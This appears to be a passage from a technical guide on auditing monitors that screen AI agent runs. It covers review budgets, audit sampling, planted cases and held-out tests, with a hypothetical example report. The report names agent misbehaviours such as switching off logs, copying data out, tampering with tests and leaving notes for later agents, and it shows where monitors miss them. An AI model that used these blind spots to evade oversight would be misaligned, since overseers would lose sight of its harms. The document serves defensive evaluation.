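| 200 / 0 / 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 / 40 / 10 | 13 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 100 / 80 / 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 0 / 0 / 200 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If a team moves 50 places out of the main queue, it misses one serious run of a known kind a day and catches about two of a new kind a week, so it catches fewer serious runs overall. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a team should instead rank items by how much a review would reduce harm, which also depends on whether the reviewer can fix the problem, how much is at stake, and how much time and effort the review takes. The first case of a new kind may be more useful to review than the day's fourteenth familiar case, because the team can use it to change the filter.

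With 40 places, each of the three unusual kinds has a 10% chance of being read on a given day, so each takes ten days on average to find. If engineers then add all three to the main filter and it catches them as often as it catches known kinds, reviewers find another 2.6 serious runs a day in the main queue. The total rises to 15.6, compared with 14 when every place went to the main queue. The gain disappears if reviewers do not recognise what they read, or if the new kinds all look routine.

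Grouping runs matters as much as the number of places. Suppose a software update makes another 10,000 harmless runs look unusual. Without grouping, 40 reviews would find a new kind of warning about once in 100 days. If the extra runs form only 20 new groups, the rate falls only from 0.30 to 0.29 a day. However, the software may put a new harm into a large harmless group, where a reviewer who opens one run is unlikely to see it.

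Random reads almost never find a rare event. Ten a day would find one of the five new serious runs about once in 55 years. They are useful for estimating what the filter misses and for catching behaviour that looks routine but is spreading. If agents began leaving notes for one another in 1% of all runs, ten random reads a day would include such a run about once every ten days, and 20 a day about once every five, even if the monitor and the novelty detector both scored every such run as ordinary.

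## How to measure what a filter has closed

Random reads rarely find a rare harm, but a team that reads only escalated runs cannot know how many warnings its filter has missed. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved that labels on escalated items alone cannot put a useful limit on the number of misses. Those labels would be the same whether every closed item were harmless or every closed item were harmful.

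A team can get better evidence by checking a sample of closed runs, planting harmful runs, or testing the filter on a kind of harm withheld from it. Sampling can reveal any harm a reader would recognise, but it requires a huge number of checks when harm is rare. Planting requires far fewer runs, but it only tests for harms somebody thought to plant. Testing on a withheld kind of harm uses known harms as stand-ins for future ones.

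### Audit samples and the rule of three

An *audit sample* consists of closed items that a team draws by chance and has people examine. If a share *p* of the closed items is harmful, the chance that *n* random checks find no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

This approximation, called the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report operations without complications, for any *n* above 30. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

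Suppose the only serious runs left unread at the hypothetical company are the five of new kinds. Each day, staff check a random sample of 1,000 of the roughly one million unread runs, five times as many as they read in the ordinary queue. Each of the five has a 0.1% chance of being sampled, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. If staff find none that day, the rule of three still gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the harm rate, or about 3,000 missed runs.

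The checks find a missed run about one day in 200. On that day, scaling up one find in 1,000 checks gives an estimate of 1,000 missed runs. The daily estimates average five, which is the true figure, but no single day's estimate is close to it.

Pooling results from many days gives a tighter limit. If staff found nothing in a year of checks, the limit would fall to about eight missed runs a day. If the filter actually missed five runs a day, staff would find about two of them over the year. But pooling works only if the filter and the agents' behaviour stay the same, and a harm that began last week would barely change the pooled result.

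Choosing runs more cleverly can't remove the problem. To rule out five or more misses in one day with 95% confidence, staff would have to check about 450,000 random runs and find no misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved a lower limit on the number of checks that applies even if auditors use each result to choose the next run. Here, an audit that wrongly gives the all-clear at most 5% of the time, and correctly gives it at least 95% of the time when there are no misses, needs at least 180,000 checks on average.

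Lawyers face a milder version of this problem when they search company files for evidence. They call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant *elusion*. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points, and some lawyers became fixated on that sample size. At the hypothetical company, an error of two percentage points would be 20,000 runs a day.

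Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample can make a poor search look perfect. In his example, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 25%. The other 3,000 are among 100,000 documents that the search did not return. A sample of 100 of these unreturned documents contains no relevant ones about 5% of the time, and the estimated recall is then 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small. A team that audits its own filter has the same incentive, so it should publish the upper bound on misses along with the number it found.

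### Checking unusual runs more often

Suppose four of the five buried runs are among the day's 10,000 most unusual. If staff make all 1,000 checks within that group, each of the four has a 10% chance of being checked. Staff then find at least one buried run on about 34% of days (1 − 0.9⁴), compared with 0.5% for a random sample of all unread runs.

Those checks provide no information about the other 990,000 runs. To estimate the total, the team has to give every run some chance of selection, and then count each find in inverse proportion to that chance. For example, it could divide the checks like this:

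| Group | Unread runs | Checks | Chance that staff check a given run | Missed runs that each find represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most unusual | 10,000 | 900 | 9% | 11 |
| All others | about 990,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 9,900 |

Staff find an average of 0.36 of the four unusual runs a day, and counting each as 11.1 gives an average of 4 a day. They find the fifth about once in 9,900 days, and counting it as 9,900 adds an average of 1 a day, which brings the total to the correct 5. If the team treated the 1,000 checks as an ordinary random sample, it would estimate about 360 missed runs a day.

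Weighting the checks toward unusual runs makes finding a missed warning more likely, but it also raises the upper limit on how many warnings the filter could have missed. If 100 checks of ordinary runs find nothing, the rule of three puts that limit at nearly 30,000 for those runs, ten times the limit if all 1,000 checks were spread evenly and found nothing. Weighting therefore suits a team that mainly wants to discover new kinds of warning, but not one that wants a low upper limit on total misses.

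Pinterest uses a more gradual version of this method to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. It weights each post by

views × (risk score + a small constant).

The constant gives every post some chance of selection, however low its score. A post's chance *p* of selection in any one draw is its weight divided by the total weight. To estimate the number of missed runs in the same way, a team would make *m* draws, add up 1/*p* for each harmful run drawn, and divide the sum by *m*.

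In three policy areas, adding the risk score to the weights raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by 6 to 11 times. In a simulation, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Weighting by the score's fourth power relied on it too heavily and made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself did. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63% while the estimate stayed almost unbiased.

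Pinterest's risk scores come from models that detect known violations. If a team weighted its audit by its own monitor's score, the audit would rarely include a new kind of warning that the monitor scored low. Weighting by a novelty score would be better, although it would not help with harms that look routine.

Because the base rate is so low, auditors' false alarms can also overwhelm the result, as Dobi and colleagues point out. If auditors at the hypothetical company wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless runs, those errors alone would add about 1,000 missed runs a day to the estimate from a purely random sample. A second reader should therefore examine every find.

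Harms that auditors miss are harder to correct for. If auditors recognise only half of the harmful runs they read, the upper limit after 1,000 checks that find no harm doubles to about 6,000. If they never recognise a new kind of harm, a larger sample does not help.

When an audit finds a miss, the team will want to improve the filter. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that labels used to change a filter cannot also be used to certify the changed version, so the team needs a fresh sample.

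### Planted cases

If 20 runs in a million are serious, a team would have to read about five million randomly chosen runs to see 100 serious ones. It could instead plant 100 harmful transcripts in the stream and count how many lead a reviewer to act. If 90 do, the true rate for cases like those is probably between 83% and 94%.

Airports test their baggage screeners with *threat image projection*. Software adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to between 1% and 4% of the X-ray images of passengers' bags. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether it added one.

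In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether airport screeners' success at spotting planted images predicts their success at spotting real objects. They compared results from about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners.

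Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in covert tests. A catch rate one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50% higher odds of passing. But screeners caught only 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. Planted cases are therefore better for comparing screeners, or versions of a monitor, than for estimating how many real threats they catch. Even a rough comparison required about 100 planted images per screener, and more when most screeners caught over 90%.

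Planted images may be easier to spot partly because some look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible flaws in about one image in six. Screeners were better at spotting threats that lined up poorly with the rest of the bag, but the researchers estimate that removing this flaw would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Screeners may also recognize images they have seen before. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the catch rate rose over the four years, but they could not tell how much of the rise came from screeners' skill and how much from seeing the same images again.

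For new kinds of harm, the main problem is that the planted cases contain familiar threats. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* explains that screeners learn what threats look like and match what they see to those memories. Planted guns and knives test that matching. The covert tests used the same categories of item, so they provide no evidence about whether screeners would detect an unfamiliar type of weapon.

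A company has the same problem if it bases planted transcripts on its monitor's list of misbehaviour, or replays an incident it has already used to improve the monitor. It could instead ask people who have not seen the monitor's instructions to invent some of the cases. Once engineers have used one of these cases to adjust the monitor, that case counts as a known kind in later tests.

To test the whole path to a reviewer's decision, including later filters and handovers, the team has to plant the cases before the monitor. Twenty planted cases a day could take up a tenth of the hypothetical company's 200 daily review places. The team has to keep the cases out of the training data, and reviewers should finish their assessment before they learn whether a run was a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the system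 planted nothing in it.

### Held-out tests as a routine

A team can run a held-out test before each release of its filter:

1. Sort past harms into kinds by how they work, and keep close variants of a case together.
2. Choose one kind and remove it from the training examples, the data for recalibration and thresholds, and the written instructions, including any worked examples.
3. Set the threshold on harmless runs so that the filter escalates no more than staff can read.
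4. Train the filter several times without that kind and several times with it, then score the same test cases each time. Keep the test cases out of training in both versions.
5. Repeat this for every other kind.

A fixed review budget prevents a filter from looking good simply because it escalates more. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a set of simple detection rules found 73% of simulated attacks while raising 4,640 false alarms a day, but only 1% within a limit of 100 false alarms. A small budget also requires a lot of harmless test data to set the escalation threshold. The hypothetical company can read 0.02% of its runs, so only two of 10,000 harmless runs would score above the threshold. With 500,000, about 100 would, which makes the threshold much more stable.

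Training a model several times shows how much its results vary by chance, as ModernBERT's did. A prompted monitor needs no retraining, but it may need to be called several times on the same input. Kisielewicz and colleagues edited web attacks until the zero-shot model Jev scored them just below the escalation threshold. When they sent those requests to Jev five more times, it escalated them in 60% of its answers.

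For each kind of warning, the team should report the gap between the two versions of the filter, the range across repeated training runs, and the number of incidents that left nothing for a reviewer to find. It should report the result for the worst kind alongside the average, because it does not know which of the old kinds the next new one will resemble.

It also helps to *split the data by date*, fitting the filter on earlier data and testing it on later data. This includes changes in ordinary activity, which a test that withholds only one kind of warning leaves out. The team still has to score any new kinds separately, and it should date each harm by when people first learned of it, since an official record may appear much later.

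A pretrained model weakens both tests, because the team cannot remove a kind of harm from what the model has already learned. When the training data is undisclosed, as with Jev and Clef, the team also does not know whether the data covered the withheld kind of harm.

Testing on harms published after the model's release reduces this uncertainty, but leaves few cases. Kisielewicz and colleagues found only five suitable exploits published after the release of Clef, which escalated four of them. Clef's provider does not give it a version number, so the model may have changed since its release. Kisielewicz and colleagues also tried T0, a language model trained before the Log4Shell attack became public. T0 ranked two common types of attack below harmless requests, so it was too weak for a useful test.

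Teams can also use unpublished incidents or invent a harm that has no public description. An invented harm may still resemble something in the training data, but the model cannot recall a report about it.

### An example report

Suppose the hypothetical company tests a monitor that it trained on five kinds of harm. The first part of its report might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Review budget | 200 of 1,000,000 runs a day, with the threshold set on 500,000 harmless runs |
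| Withheld in each test | One kind of harm, from training, recalibration, thresholds and instructions |
| Repetitions | Five training runs for each version |
| Pretrained model | Training data undisclosed |
| Audit sample | 1,000 random unread runs a day for 30 days; no harm found; up to about 100 missed runs a day remain possible |
| Planted cases, all of known kinds | Reviewers acted on 279 of 300 (93%) |

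The second part gives the held-out results. An incident counts as caught if at least one of its runs is escalated within the budget. The figures are averages over the five training runs, rounded to whole incidents.

| Kind of harm | Test incidents | Caught when known | Caught when withheld | Range when withheld | Lost when withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using unneeded credentials | 200 | 194 (97%) | 188 (94%) | 185–191 | 12 |
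| Switching off logs | 120 | 116 (97%) | 110 (92%) | 107–112 | 10 |
| Copying data out | 100 | 96 (96%) | 91 (91%) | 88–94 | 9 |
| Tampering with tests | 60 | 57 (95%) | 54 (90%) | 52–56 | 6 |
| Leaving notes that later agents follow | 20 | 18 (90%) | 1 (5%) | 0–3 | 19 |
| All kinds | 500 | 481 (96%) | 444 (89%) | | 56 |

When the monitor had not trained on incidents with notes, it missed 19 of the 20 in the test. A summary could leave this out and still truthfully state that the monitor catches 96% of known harm and 89% of withheld harm, that reviewers acted on 93% of planted cases, and that a month of audits found nothing. The misses barely affect the 89% average because incidents with notes make up only 4% of the test incidents. If each kind of incident counted equally, the average for withheld harm would be 74%.

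The audit could easily have missed the problem. If five runs with such notes went unread every day, 30,000 random checks would have about a 14% chance of finding at least one. The planted cases could not have revealed the problem either, because the monitor had trained on every kind of case they included.

The monitor the company releases will have trained on the notes and should catch about 90% of similar ones. The 5% catch rate suggests that it could miss most incidents of the next kind of harm that shares few signs with the old ones. Twenty incidents are too few for a precise figure, but even a true catch rate of 25%, near the top of the range consistent with the result, would leave three in four such incidents unread.
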